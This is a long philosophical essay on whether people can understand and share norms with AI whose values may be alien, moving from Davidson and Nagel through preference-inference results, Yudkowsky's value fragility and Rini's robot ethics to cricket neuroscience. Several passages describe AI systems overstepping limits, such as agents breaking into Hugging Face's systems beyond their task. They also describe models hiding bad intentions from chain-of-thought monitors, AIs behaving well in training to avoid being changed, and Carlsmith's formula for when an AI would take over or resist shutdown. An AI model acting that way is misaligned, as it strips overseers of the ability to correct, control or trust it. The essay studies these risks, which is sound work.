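Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), calling it a form of idealism to hold that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* explains that "we" covers anyone whose mental capacities are not significantly above or below Nagel's own. So the position can't be defended by saying that people with much better brains could conceive of more, because those people would no longer count as "us".

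Nagel asks the reader to imagine people with a permanent mental age of nine. They know a great deal about the world but can never understand some things, such as Gödel's theorem or general relativity. If everyone were like this, those things would be just as true, but nobody could conceive of them. Nagel then imagines higher beings who stand to us as we stand to these people. They could correctly say that we can't conceive of some aspects of the world. Those aspects would still exist if the higher beings never had.

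Like McGinn's claim that human minds are cognitively closed to some properties, Nagel's story makes it seem arrogant to suppose that nothing exists beyond what we can conceive of. In *Nagel on Conceivability*, Edward (2009) accepts that the story is intuitive but objects that it doesn't answer Nagel's opponents, who know they are departing from common sense and believe an argument requires them to. He compares it to rejecting determinism by explaining why people find it natural to believe in free will. As Nagel reports the opponents' argument, anyone who speaks of things beyond our conception has to use some general idea of ours, such as existence, and a general idea can't apply to anything beyond the particular kinds of thing we have ideas of. In the case of AI, this would mean that our concept of a value applies only to kinds of value we could conceive of. Edward points out that this claimed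 limit on general ideas badly needs a justification, and that Nagel never tells us what justification his opponents gave.

A Davidsonian could reply that Nagel has described only local incomprehension. The people in his example speak a language that translates into part of ours. They agree with other adults about what is on the table and who is upset, so we don't doubt that they have minds or that they can see that we do. If higher beings stood in the same relation to us, we would understand much of what they said and wanted. We might even understand their values better than their physics. A nine-year-old can't follow a proof of Gödel's theorem, but she knows what it is like to want to solve a puzzle, so she has some idea why a logician might spend years on such a proof.

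Another reply uses Edward's own example. A child who knows the rules of chess is watching a game when one player resigns. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board, but the child can't follow. They test her and find she can understand such explanations only in simple positions and will never understand this one. She has every concept the explanation uses, including king, move and checkmate. So a mind can have all the concepts needed to state a truth and still be unable to understand it.

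Nagel calls Davidson an idealist because Davidson denies that another language could state a truth that ours can't. Edward uses the chess example to argue that the charge doesn't follow. Higher beings might state truths in our own vocabulary that we could never understand, and Davidson could accept this. The same could happen with values. An AI might aim for a certain balance among the interests of ten thousand people. It could define that balance in ordinary words, but nobody could see why one outcome had it and another didn't. This value, like a goal too large for anyone to hold in mind, would be incomprehensible in practice but not in the strict sense.

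General relativity is a harder case for the Davidsonian. Probably no one could build the idea of curved spacetime out of concepts that a nine-year-old has. If no one could, Davidson would have to give up the claim that our language can state every truth, but he could keep the argument from charity, which needs only a large overlap.

### What a credit score means

Large overlap is easier to find in a person who points at a passing boat than in a neural network. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that philosophical theories of meaning can still explain what the states of such systems are about. In their example, a woman called Lucie applies for a mortgage. An AI system called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, and the bank turns her down. She wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness.

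The bank shows Lucie the network, which has ten layers of 128 artificial neurons and about 150,000 connections. She sees about 100,000 numbers representing her finances and social media activity go in and 550 come out. She cannot tell from this why the output is about credit. Before training, the same network could equally have become a program for guessing people's political affiliation or favourite films. It became a credit scorer because its programmers trained it on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its outputs came close to the scores human assessors had given.

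Cappelen and Dever favour externalism, the view that what a word or state is about depends partly on its history and surroundings. On Saul Kripke's version, a speaker can refer to Aristotle even if most of what she believes about him is false, because her use of the name goes back through other speakers to him. Cappelen and Dever think existing externalist theories are too closely modelled on human beings, so they look for more abstract versions that could also cover AI. SmartCredit's output could then be about credit risk because of its causal history, even if nothing inside the system resembles a banker's thoughts.

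If this is right, a system can be very unlike us and still have states whose meaning we can give in plain English. That weakens the comparison with crickets for systems trained on human data. But a system's training history may not settle what its states mean. SmartCredit learned to match the scores of human assessors, so a score of 550 could mean that Lucie is a poor risk or that an assessor would have rated her as one. If the assessors were biased, one of these could be true and the other false. If a system developed a concept that corresponded to nothing in its human data, externalism might imply that the concept was about something without giving us any way to grasp what.

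We can know what a state is about without knowing what the system wants, if it wants anything. SmartCredit represents Lucie as a bad risk, but it doesn't care whether the bank gets its money back.

### Tea, coffee and three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's behaviour alone doesn't show what it prefers, however much behaviour we observe. For example, if an agent always takes tea when it could have coffee, we can't conclude from that alone that it prefers tea.

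They describe an agent's behaviour by its policy π, which gives the action it takes in every situation. They explain the policy with two further things. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, according to how much the agent values it. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and so includes all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward fit the behaviour if

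p(R) = π

Many different pairs satisfy this equation. Here are three for the tea-drinker.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How it chooses | Best drink for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher reward | Tea |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower reward | Coffee |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are | Either |

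The perverse agent hates tea and always picks what it hates. No further observation could refute this description, absurd as it sounds. If we add cocoa to the menu, the rational planner picks the drink with the highest R and the perverse planner picks the drink with the lowest −R, which is the same drink. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner makes the two fit. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy.

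*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, contrasts preferences with physics. If two physical theories make all the same predictions, we can safely use either. But if we mean to act on an agent's preferences, it matters which explanation of them we accept. A helpful robot that accepts the rational explanation will bring the agent tea, while one that accepts the perverse explanation will bring coffee.

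If the rewards can be anything from −1 to 1, a robot that always brings tea could be giving the agent −1 when coffee would have given it 1, a loss of 2. Choosing between them by coin toss reduces the largest possible average loss to 1, and the robot can't do better without knowing more about the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that every policy risks at least half of the largest loss any policy could suffer.

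Simplicity can't tell us whether an agent loves something or hates it, even though scientists often use it to choose between theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. No pair can be much simpler than the behaviour it fits, since applying the planner to the reward produces that behaviour. But a programmer who already has a description of the behaviour needs only a few more lines to construct any of the pairs in the table. For the rational one, she gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. She can also turn any explanation into its opposite by putting one minus sign on the planner and one on the reward, which barely changes its complexity.

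The rational explanation sounds right for tea, but applied to a whole human life it would be as silly as the others, because it would imply that a man who loses at chess wanted to lose. A sensible explanation has to specify where people go wrong and by how much. In one experiment, for instance, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that an explanation with all such details would be more complicated than the silly ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They don't prove this, and they note that measures of simplicity depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the correct explanation was a single character.

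Their paper is about learning what humans want, but the proofs don't depend on the agent being human, so they apply equally to people trying to learn what an AI wants. The conjecture, however, does depend on human irrationality being messy. For an AI with a short, explicit goal and an efficient planner, the correct explanation might be as simple as the wrong ones, in which case simplicity couldn't help us choose between them.

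### The assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree. Behaviour and simplicity are not enough to determine what someone wants, so people must also be relying on shared "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable conduct. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, express the same point in terms of information entropy: H(R, p) > H(π). A reward R and a planner p together contain more information than the behaviour π, so the extra information must come from another source.

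One common assumption is that agents are noisily rational. They make mistakes, but the more they value an option, the more likely they are to choose it. In the simplest version,

P(tea) = e^R(tea) / (e^R(tea) + e^R(coffee))

An agent that valued the two drinks equally would take each half the time, and one that hated tea would mostly take coffee. So if the agent mostly takes tea, it must value tea more. If it takes tea three times out of four, it values tea about 1.1 units more than coffee, because e^1.1 is about 3. The assumption rules out agents that choose what they value less and agents that choose out of habit.

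Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter likewise prefers planners that are mostly reasonable by the interpreter's own standards. Anscombe's demand narrows the rewards by favouring explanations in which the agent sees some recognisable good in what it does. On this reading, the philosophers were describing assumptions that people have to make when interpreting one another's behaviour, because they can't find those assumptions in the behaviour itself.

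Noisy rationality is often wrong about people because they make the same mistakes again and again. Under this model, a woman who has tried for years to stop smoking but still buys cigarettes every morning would appear to value smoking very highly. We know better because we make many other assumptions, which Gorman and Armstrong say can seem too trivial to state. One example is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others concern how to settle conflicts among a person's values, such as the assumption that moral values matter more than tastes. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would be prohibitively complex to write out.

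Even people don't share all of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values. But these differences are small compared with those that might separate people from an AI. If a woman smiles over her tea and says it is lovely, we conclude that she likes it, because we assume that people smile and say such things when they are pleased. A language model can produce the same words because it learned them from people who liked tea, so the words alone are much weaker evidence of what it values.

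We call an agent capable because it succeeds at things, and to count something as a success we must already have some idea of what the agent was trying to do. The perverse tea-drinker, for example, could be described as extremely good at getting what it hates. So it may not be safer to assume that a highly capable AI is rational on the grounds that it would make fewer mistakes than we do.

If we assume that an AI is perfectly rational, experiments become much more useful. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments can resolve one kind of doubt about the reward. For example, an agent that takes tea may like tea or may want to empty the tin, and we can find out which by giving it a tin that never runs out. With a powerful AI, though, nobody could safely run some of the most informative tests, such as giving it the chance to take control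 of its own computers.

Our picture of an agent may also be wrong in more than one way at once. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one possible hand of his would beat, but he has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks the odds favour her. Or perhaps she wants Bob's affection, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. The two rewards are exact opposites, and Alice is rational in both cases. We could tell which reward she has from the details of her reasoning if we could look inside her head and knew what the parts of it stood for. Otherwise we would have to watch her in other games and rely on what we know about people who want money or love.

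All these methods also assume that the observer has described the situations correctly. Suppose an AI takes tea on some days and coffee on others, depending on a feature of the day that humans have no concept of. We would record the days as alike and its choices as inconsistent. An interpreter using the formula for noisy rationality would conclude that the AI was nearly indifferent between the drinks and a little careless. But the AI might care about having the right drink each day more than anything else, and might never have made a mistake.

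## The case that people and AI need common norms whatever the AI values

People can deal with someone whose wants they don't understand. A shopkeeper will sell string to a man who collects it without asking why, because both accept that he owes only the price. People might deal with an AI on similar terms. They might never learn why it wants tea one day and coffee the next, but they could live with it if it told the truth, kept its agreements and stopped when they asked.

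Without some shared norms, people could not trust an AI, correct it or bargain with it. They can rely on its reports only if it treats the fact that a statement is false as a reason not to make it. They can correct it only if it treats an objection as a reason to stop, rather than working around the person who objected. A bargain is worth making only if each side still gives the agreement some weight after getting what it wanted. People can feed a cricket, trap it or predict when it will chirp, but they can't bargain with it.

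Common norms are standards of conduct or justification that both people and an AI recognise, even if their final goals differ. Some writers think shared rules of conduct are enough, while others want a shared way of giving and judging reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky once argued that an AI which shapes the future must share nearly everything humans value for its own sake, and if he is right, common norms are not enough.

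### Sharing final values

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that inherits human values in detail, including the standards by which people revise their values. He would be happy with a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like us, enjoy things he couldn't empathise with and pursue "incomprehensible objectives". But he thinks such a future would have to grow out of human values, because the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximizer lacks.

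Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. He describes a mind that has nearly every human value, and no others, but doesn't mind repetition. It works out which single experience is best by its values, then replays that experience until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. Most people would find the result worthless. In a similar case, a mind values the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend but doesn't care whether the discovery or the friend is real. In another, a mind makes real discoveries but doesn't value experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

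Any intelligent mind has a reason to try new things, because it may find something better. Yudkowsky argues that most machines would do so only as long as they expected to gain from it overall, so they need not get bored as people do. Suppose new experiences are worth anything from 0 to 100 units, with every value equally likely, and the best one so far is worth 99. If the machine spends a day on something new, it gets 49 units less on average than if it repeats the best one. It has a 1 percent chance of finding something better, by half a unit on average, so it can expect to gain 0.005 units on each later day. Trying something new is therefore worthwhile only if more than 9,800 days remain, and the machine will eventually stop looking and repeat its favourite. People want a steady supply of new things for their own sake, which Yudkowsky considers an accident of how evolution built us.

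A related essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of things without which the future would lose most of its value. It adds that we might want to be friends with aliens who had independently evolved just these few. They are only a small part of human values, which suggests that we need to agree with another mind less to live alongside it than to give it control of the universe.

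The boredom example also depends on a single mind that controls everything and pushes its values to the extreme. If many agents shared power, a mind that never got bored would just be one unusual agent among them. Carlsmith notes that the usual theoretical arguments for value fragility imply that slight differences between two humans, or in one human over time, would be just as disastrous under extreme optimisation. This could be a reason to doubt the arguments or to worry about powerful humans as well, although an AI's mind would probably differ from ours far more than ours differ from each other. Yudkowsky has since put less weight on near misses. In a comment Carlsmith quotes, he says his book with Soares doesn't rely much on the old thesis, because current technology is too crude to come that close to human values.

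### Sharing rules of conduct

The economist Robin Hanson has said that having laws matters more than having shared values. One argument for this is that people can check whether someone has kept a rule. We already control large organisations, which can do things no individual can, mostly by law. An inspector can find out whether a paint factory emptied its waste into the river, but she could hardly find out whether all its decisions were close to the best ones under some agreed set of values, because she would have to redo its calculations and trust its information.

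The more intelligent an agent is, the harder it is to infer its values from its behaviour, because people may not be able to predict how it would act on a given set of values. The engineers who build an AI may have some idea what values they gave it, but everyone else has to trust them unless the AI's promised behaviour is simple enough for outsiders to check.

In a 2024 paper quoted in Moore and Gottlieb's lecture slides, *Alignment*, Joel Leibo and colleagues doubt that societies rest on a hidden core of shared values. They ask instead how "societies function despite internal misalignment". On their account, people behave appropriately by answering three questions, usually without noticing: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. For example, a man at a funeral who disliked the deceased lowers his voice just as the mourners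 do. The right answers depend on context and may change quickly, but people like others to get them right and often punish those who get them wrong.

An AI could learn to lower its voice at funerals without feeling grief and without anyone knowing what it cares about. But what "such a person" does is settled only where there is an established practice, and there is none for a mind far more capable than any before it. Punishment might not work on such a mind either. Leibo and colleagues also deny that complex ethical systems are built on a shared human core. Moore and Gottlieb ask their students whether there is really nothing that people and AIs could all agree not to do, and give killing all of humanity to make paperclips as a possible example.

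Rules can look absurd to anyone who doesn't know what they are for. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume notes that he may eat the fruit of one tree but commits a crime if he takes fruit from another of the same species ten paces away, though examining the fruit would reveal no difference. He compares this with a religious rule that allows eating a fowl on Thursday but not on Friday. In his view, property rules differ from superstition because society can't exist without them. A visitor who knew nothing of human needs would think both rules pointless, and people might misjudge the customs of AIs in the same way.

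Hume also imagines a creature that can reason but knows nothing of human nature, and has to invent rules of property for us. Its most obvious idea would be to give the most property to the most virtuous people. He thinks this would destroy society, because merit is hard to judge and everyone overrates their own. So an AI that helped write common rules would need to know a good deal about people, even if it shared none of their wants.

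A fixed rule can also fail in situations nobody foresaw. Conitzer's rule against touching the Ant Hill forbids changes that the ants would have liked. Someone then has to ask what the rule was for and give reasons for their answer.

### Sharing reasons

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems and institutions need better ways to represent why people value things. Economists and AI developers mostly work with preferences, which record only that someone ranks A above B. A woman who puts her career ahead of her relationships has the same recorded preference whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Preferences can also make a disagreement over values look like a difference in taste. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation because it thinks free speech helps people find the truth, while another ranks them the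 other way round because it thinks some speech threatens people's dignity and safety. The groups can argue about these reasons and perhaps reach a compromise.

AI companies now also write values as text, for example in a "constitution" for a model, and leave the model to interpret it. Edelman and colleagues object that plain text lacks the structure to make that interpretation reliable. They propose "thick models of value", which would record how values support one another, for example that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. They compare these models to a grammar, which limits what can count as a sentence without deciding what anyone should say. An assistant that used a thick model might work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not just the longest possible life. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

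The proposal covers what people value and barely addresses the AI's own values. Still, a record of reasons would give an AI and its users something to discuss when a rule didn't fit a case. An AI with an alien final goal could take part, since one can follow an argument about free speech without caring who wins. The approach would help less with a value that depended on concepts humans lack, because a grammar based on human examples might not classify it as a value.

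### Machines as teenagers

In *Raising good robots* (2017), the philosopher Regina Rini imagines robots that show moral concern for people, other robots, most animals and sofas. They take as much care not to damage a sofa as we take with a baby, and their explanation makes no sense to us. She compares this with a move the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016 against Lee Sedol, the leading human player. Some experts took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. The move could be judged by the result because Go has clear rules about who has won, but nobody knows how to judge whether the robots are right to care about sofas.

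Whether the robots could be right depends on what morality is, and Rini contrasts two old views, which she calls Celestial and Organic. On the Celestial view, held by Plato, Kant and Sidgwick, morality is eternal and applies to anything that can make choices. On the Organic view, which she traces from Aristotle through Hume and Darwin to the twentieth-century philosopher Bernard Williams, morality grows out of the nature of a particular kind of creature. Humans reflect on what their biology and culture have given them, and try to make it consistent and justifiable to one another. Creatures with a different nature might have a different morality.

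A believer in the Celestial view might hope for machines morally better than we are. Rini imagines a driverless car that is taking your two children to school when three other children appear in the road. The car can't stop in time, so it swerves into a flooded ditch, and your children drown. From an impartial point of view, the car has done the right thing, and you object only because evolution attached you to your own children. But Rini expects people to think such a machine was getting morally worse, even if its morality really was higher than theirs. They would almost certainly shut it down if they still could, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay in 2016 after internet users taught it to praise photos of Hitler.

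The Organic view suggests making machines as similar to us as possible, which Rini thinks would take more than a few laws. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov proposed a law that a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. Suppose a pianist with gangrene in her hand will die unless a surgeon amputates it, but she swears, in a fever, that she doesn't want to live if she can't play. A robot surgeon must decide which outcome is the harm before it can apply Asimov's law, which requires understanding why someone might feel as she does.

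A robot trained to think as we do might one day ask why its makers gave it a morality fitted to human nature and not to its own. Rini calls this robot the First Robot Existentialist. The honest answer would be that this morality was useful and safe for us. The robot might then see its years of service as exploitation, and suffer. Rini thinks it would be cruel to create such a being for efficient factories and cheap care at home. Her conclusion assumes that the robot could suffer. She infers this from its training in human ways of thinking, but a machine might understand resentment without feeling it.

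Rini recommends treating intelligent machines as we treat teenagers. They would start with many of our norms, because people wouldn't allow anything else, and gradually come to their own views. She thinks people should argue with them but not reprogram them, and should intervene only to prevent obvious, immediate harm. Good parents help their children work out morality without trying to produce copies of themselves. Rini accepts that machines may end up with moral views that no human shares, on one condition: they must be able to give intelligible reasons, ones we can see someone might find morally motivating even if we disagree. Anscombe asked for much the same thing from the man who wanted a saucer of mud.

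The robots that protect sofas seem harmless but fail this condition, and it is not clear what Rini would have us do about them. A machine that had read enough human moral argument might pass too easily, because it could find an intelligible reason for almost anything, whether or not that reason had motivated it. Parents can usually judge whether a teenager means what she says, because they have lived with her for years and her mind works much as theirs do. They also expect that she will need other people all her life and so have a reason to keep listening.

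### What would bind a stronger party

A superintelligence might not need anyone, and Hume thinks people owe one another justice only because justice is useful to them. He tests this by imagining cases where justice would not be useful. After a shipwreck, he says, survivors may seize whatever will save them, no matter who owns it, and a good man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with any sword he can find.

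Hume then imagines a species of creatures who live among us and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He concludes that the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would not be under "any restraint of justice" towards them. They would keep their possessions only as long as we let them, and our compassion would be their only protection. He says we could not call this a society, which requires some degree of equality.

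People could be the weaker creatures in relation to a superintelligence. Even if they understood every rule they shared with it, it might gain nothing by following those rules. People would then depend on its kindness, and Yudkowsky and Soares trace human kindness to a history that AI training doesn't repeat. An AI that could make and repair everything it needed would also resemble another being Hume imagined, one so self-sufficient that it would be as incapable of justice as of conversation.

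Hume's examples suggest that strong groups can overestimate how unequal they are. He shared the prejudice that Europeans were superior to the native peoples of the Americas, but he says this superiority "tempted us to imagine" that the gap was like the one between humans and animals, and so to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. He also observes that men in every country are strong enough, if they act together, to keep women in something like slavery, yet women commonly break up this alliance and share in the rights of society.

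If several AIs competed for power, some might similarly have a use for people's help. Hume describes justice spreading from families to societies, and then between societies, as people discover the advantages of dealing with one another. But his account also implies that AIs would have no reason to extend justice to people once people had nothing to offer.

A follower of Kant would reject Hume's account. As Rini points out, Kant thought the rule against lying applies to all rational beings, not just humans. It still applies when the other party is too weak to retaliate. Kant may be right about what a superintelligence would owe us, but that would protect us only if the superintelligence cared about what it owed.

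People could also act before the inequality becomes too great. They could limit what an AI can do, so that it still benefits from cooperating, or try to give it motives that rule out certain acts even when it would gain from them. An AI with such motives would follow norms against those acts whether or not it needed people.

### Whether alien motives lead to disaster

Yudkowsky and Soares expect current methods to give AIs strange and messy goals, and they argue in their book that such AIs will destroy us once they are powerful enough. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs will have such goals but denies that disaster follows. He wrote his reply shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, an AI company, and says he was speaking only for himself. He calls motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, so the motives of a machine that wanted paperclips, as people understand paperclips,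 would count.

Carlsmith accepts that value is fragile when an AI cares about how the whole future turns out and optimises for it hard enough. He concludes that we shouldn't use current methods to build what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign, an AI whose values are so exactly right that people can let it run everything without correcting it. Even a perfect sovereign would take over the world, since it could do more good in charge. Carlsmith would rather build something like Yudkowsky's corrigible AI, which is safe even though its values aren't exactly right. His version follows instructions and doesn't resist when people shut it down or change its values.

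He thinks an AI's decision to go rogue depends on four features of its motives. Satisfaction (S) is how happy it is with its best option that doesn't involve going rogue. Ambition (A) is how much it wants the power it could gain. Failure aversion (F) is how much it wants to avoid the consequences of a failed attempt, and inhibition (I) is how averse it is to the acts that an attempt would require. As a simple way to combine them, suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p. The AI goes rogue if

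p × A − (1 − p) × F − I > S

Let A be 100, F be 50 and S be 10. With no inhibition and a 30 percent chance of success, the left side is −5, which is less than S, so the AI behaves. If its chance of success rises to 90 percent, the left side is 85 and the AI rebels. An inhibition worth 80 would reduce the left side to 5, and the AI would behave again. In Hume's case of unequal power, p is close to 1, so fear of failure makes almost no difference and only satisfaction and inhibition can hold the AI back.

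Yudkowsky and Soares say that at least one of an AI's many preferences will probably be open-ended, meaning that more matter and energy would always let the AI satisfy it a little better. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI some ambition but doesn't show that it will try to take over, unless it has almost nothing to lose by trying. He is thinking mainly of AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help with alignment research. People may be able to restrict these AIs' options enough to make a takeover attempt risky.

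The inhibitions he has in mind apply to acts, whatever the outcome. An AI that wanted to minimize lying might tell one lie to prevent five, but an AI with a rule against lying would refuse to lie now, even if it predicted that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later. Similarly, an AI that follows instructions would let people shut it down today, even though it couldn't follow any instructions tomorrow. It might still work hard to make its owner money over ten years, but only because it was instructed to.

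Yudkowsky has argued that very capable agents won't have motives like these, because they will come to maximise one consistent utility function. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for instance, can pay to swap one for another until it is back where it started, with less money. Carlsmith answers that an agent with a rule against lying needn't have circular preferences at any given moment. At each moment it cares about not lying then, so its preferences change over time, and time doesn't appear in the theorems in question. He also suspects that small inconsistencies would do an agent little harm. People who want to succeed usually gain more from going to the gym or learning public speaking than from perfecting the structure of their preferences.

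Carlsmith thinks that small errors do less damage in a rule about acts than in a goal for the whole future. He compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour throughout training. The second AI might go wrong in some unusual case. But two honest people, Bob and Sally, would also disagree about a few far-fetched cases, and that is no reason to expect Bob to deceive us. Honesty and schmonesty mainly need to agree in the cases the AI will actually meet.

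An image classifier may recognise cats in ways that no person would, and fail on pictures altered to fool it, yet still sort new photographs reliably. Producing the most cat-like image possible is a harder test, because the search tends to find images that the classifier gets wrong. Rejecting forbidden acts seems to Carlsmith more like sorting photographs. He has seen arguments, which he considers underdeveloped, that slightly wrong values would ruin the future, but no similar arguments that slightly wrong rules would lead a well-behaved AI to seize power.

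If he is right, people and an AI could share a rule against lying even if the AI's version used a concept nobody could translate. The two versions would only have to forbid the same acts in the situations that mattered.

Carlsmith admits that an AI could obey a rule against lying and still be dangerous. An AI that wants power but is forbidden to lie will look for a way to get power without lying, and if there are many ways, it will probably find one. If the AI gives the rule too little weight, it may decide that taking over is worth a lie. If it gives the rule too much, it may be too afraid of saying anything false to be useful. The rule may also stop making sense to the AI when the AI's picture of the world changes. These problems would arise even if the AI had a perfectly human concept of honesty.

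Alien motives also make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations. An AI with such motives might behave well in training only to stop people from changing it. Carlsmith takes some comfort from how well current models behave in situations that differ from their training. But those models have had few real chances to take over, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do if they could expect to succeed.

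Yudkowsky and Soares object that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike those in its training, because it would have more options. Carlsmith hopes developers can limit increases in an AI's abilities to settings where it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level before relying on it. He recognises that a misjudged bid for power is much more serious than a misclassified cat, and so would require a far higher standard of reliability. He also wants early AIs to help find a way to avoid building superintelligences with such motives.

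### Goal alignment and value alignment

Developers face a version of the same choice between obedience and shared principles. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal people set it, which includes following instructions and working out what people are trying to achieve. Value alignment is whether it can hold high-level principles and act reasonably on them when its instructions conflict, when a situation is unfamiliar, or when people want to mislead it. He grants that the boundary is blurry, because an AI that truly cares about a goal has to consider the intentions behind it. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls his account of alignment a very good but partial answer to the question of what an AI should be aligned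 to, and to whom.

Carlsmith's safe instruction-follower would need inhibitions that hold in situations it wasn't trained for. Pachocki treats that as a matter of values, although the instruction-follower sounds like a case of goal alignment. He describes how an AI can follow a rule without serving the rule's purpose. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they respected a boundary against manipulating people into giving them access, but did other things that were outside their task and contrary to the spirit of the values they had learned elsewhere.

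Pachocki describes two main ways to train an AI in values, and both have weaknesses. Developers can reward behaviour that fits a written specification, which works well on average but depends heavily on which situations the training covers. Or they can build on the good conduct described in the text the model first learned from. Hard enough training may then teach such a model to adapt its good-sounding reasoning to whatever achieves its objective. That would defeat Rini's test, because the model could give an intelligible justification for whatever it did.

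OpenAI tries to detect such reasoning mainly by monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company tries not to reward or penalise this text, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less dependable because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and are better at manipulating it when they do write it out.

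Pachocki wants future AIs to keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. The weaker creatures Hume imagined would need the same from the people who ruled them. Pachocki doesn't think any lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers agree on shared safety standards.

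## How far the comparison with crickets holds

So far the cricket has represented any creature that can't understand us. Biologists' findings about real crickets affect how much the comparison can show about AI.

### How a female finds a male

A male cricket sings, and a female that hears a suitable song walks towards him. Her eardrums are on her front legs, and a tube inside her body connects them, so sound reaches both sides of each eardrum. The eardrums vibrate differently depending on where the song comes from, and she turns towards the side with the stronger vibration.

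A female cricket also has to pick out the song of her own species. The song of the two-spotted cricket consists of chirps of three to five short pulses each (*Song pattern recognition in crickets based on a delay-line and coincidence-detector mechanism*). *Sequential Filtering Processes Shape Feature Detection in Crickets* (Hedwig, 2016) describes a series of filters that a sound has to pass. The ear responds best to the right pitch, neurons in the thorax respond best to pulses of the right length, and a circuit in the brain detects the right rhythm.

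Schöneich, Kostarakos and Hedwig (2015), in *An auditory feature detection circuit for sound pattern recognition*, traced that last circuit and found that it has only five neurons. They recorded from single neurons while playing altered chirps to females. Each pulse of sound produces two signals. One goes straight to a neuron that detects coincidences, and the other reaches it after a fixed delay. If the delay is 40 milliseconds and the next pulse begins 40 milliseconds after the first, its direct signal arrives together with the first pulse's delayed signal, and the detector responds strongly. If the next pulse begins after 60 milliseconds, the delayed signal arrives 20 milliseconds too early and the response is weak. The female's song preference depends largely on the length of this delay. A later study, *A small, computationally flexible network produces the phenotypic diversity of song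 recognition* (2021), found that one small network of this kind could produce the song preferences of many cricket species.

The roboticist Barbara Webb built robots that find a singing male in much the same way. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Phonotaxis in crickets and robots*, she made the first from Lego, and a later one could respond to recordings of real crickets. Webb and Harrison's *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots* describes a version with four artificial neurons. Two receive sound from microphones on the left and right, and the other two steer. A louder sound makes a neuron fire sooner and more often, which turns the robot towards the louder side. In *A simple latency-dependent spiking-neuron model of cricket phonotaxis*, Webb and Scutt (2000) gave a robot the tests that biologists had given crickets, such as choosing between two songs or finding a song played from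 above while another sound came from one side. It behaved much like a cricket in every test except the "split-song" test.

Anscombe considered trying to get something the most basic sign of wanting it. The robot shows this sign, though nobody thinks it wants a mate. A female cricket's walk towards a song is therefore weak evidence that she cares about anything.

### Whether crickets feel pain

Signs of pain would be better evidence, because an animal in pain has something that matters to it. Biologists distinguish pain from nociception, which is the detection of harmful stimuli and can trigger a reflex without the animal feeling anything.

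Thomas White, Kate Lynch and colleagues at the University of Sydney looked for evidence of pain in crickets in a 2026 study, *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*. They bought 80 adult crickets, half of them male, and put each one through three conditions in random order, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can insects feel pain*. They held a soldering iron heated to 65 °C against one antenna for five seconds, touched the antenna with an unheated probe, or left it alone. The heat was potentially painful but not high enough to cause lasting damage. After each treatment, they watched the cricket for ten minutes. The study was blinded, so whoever scored the crickets' behaviour did not know which treatment each had received.

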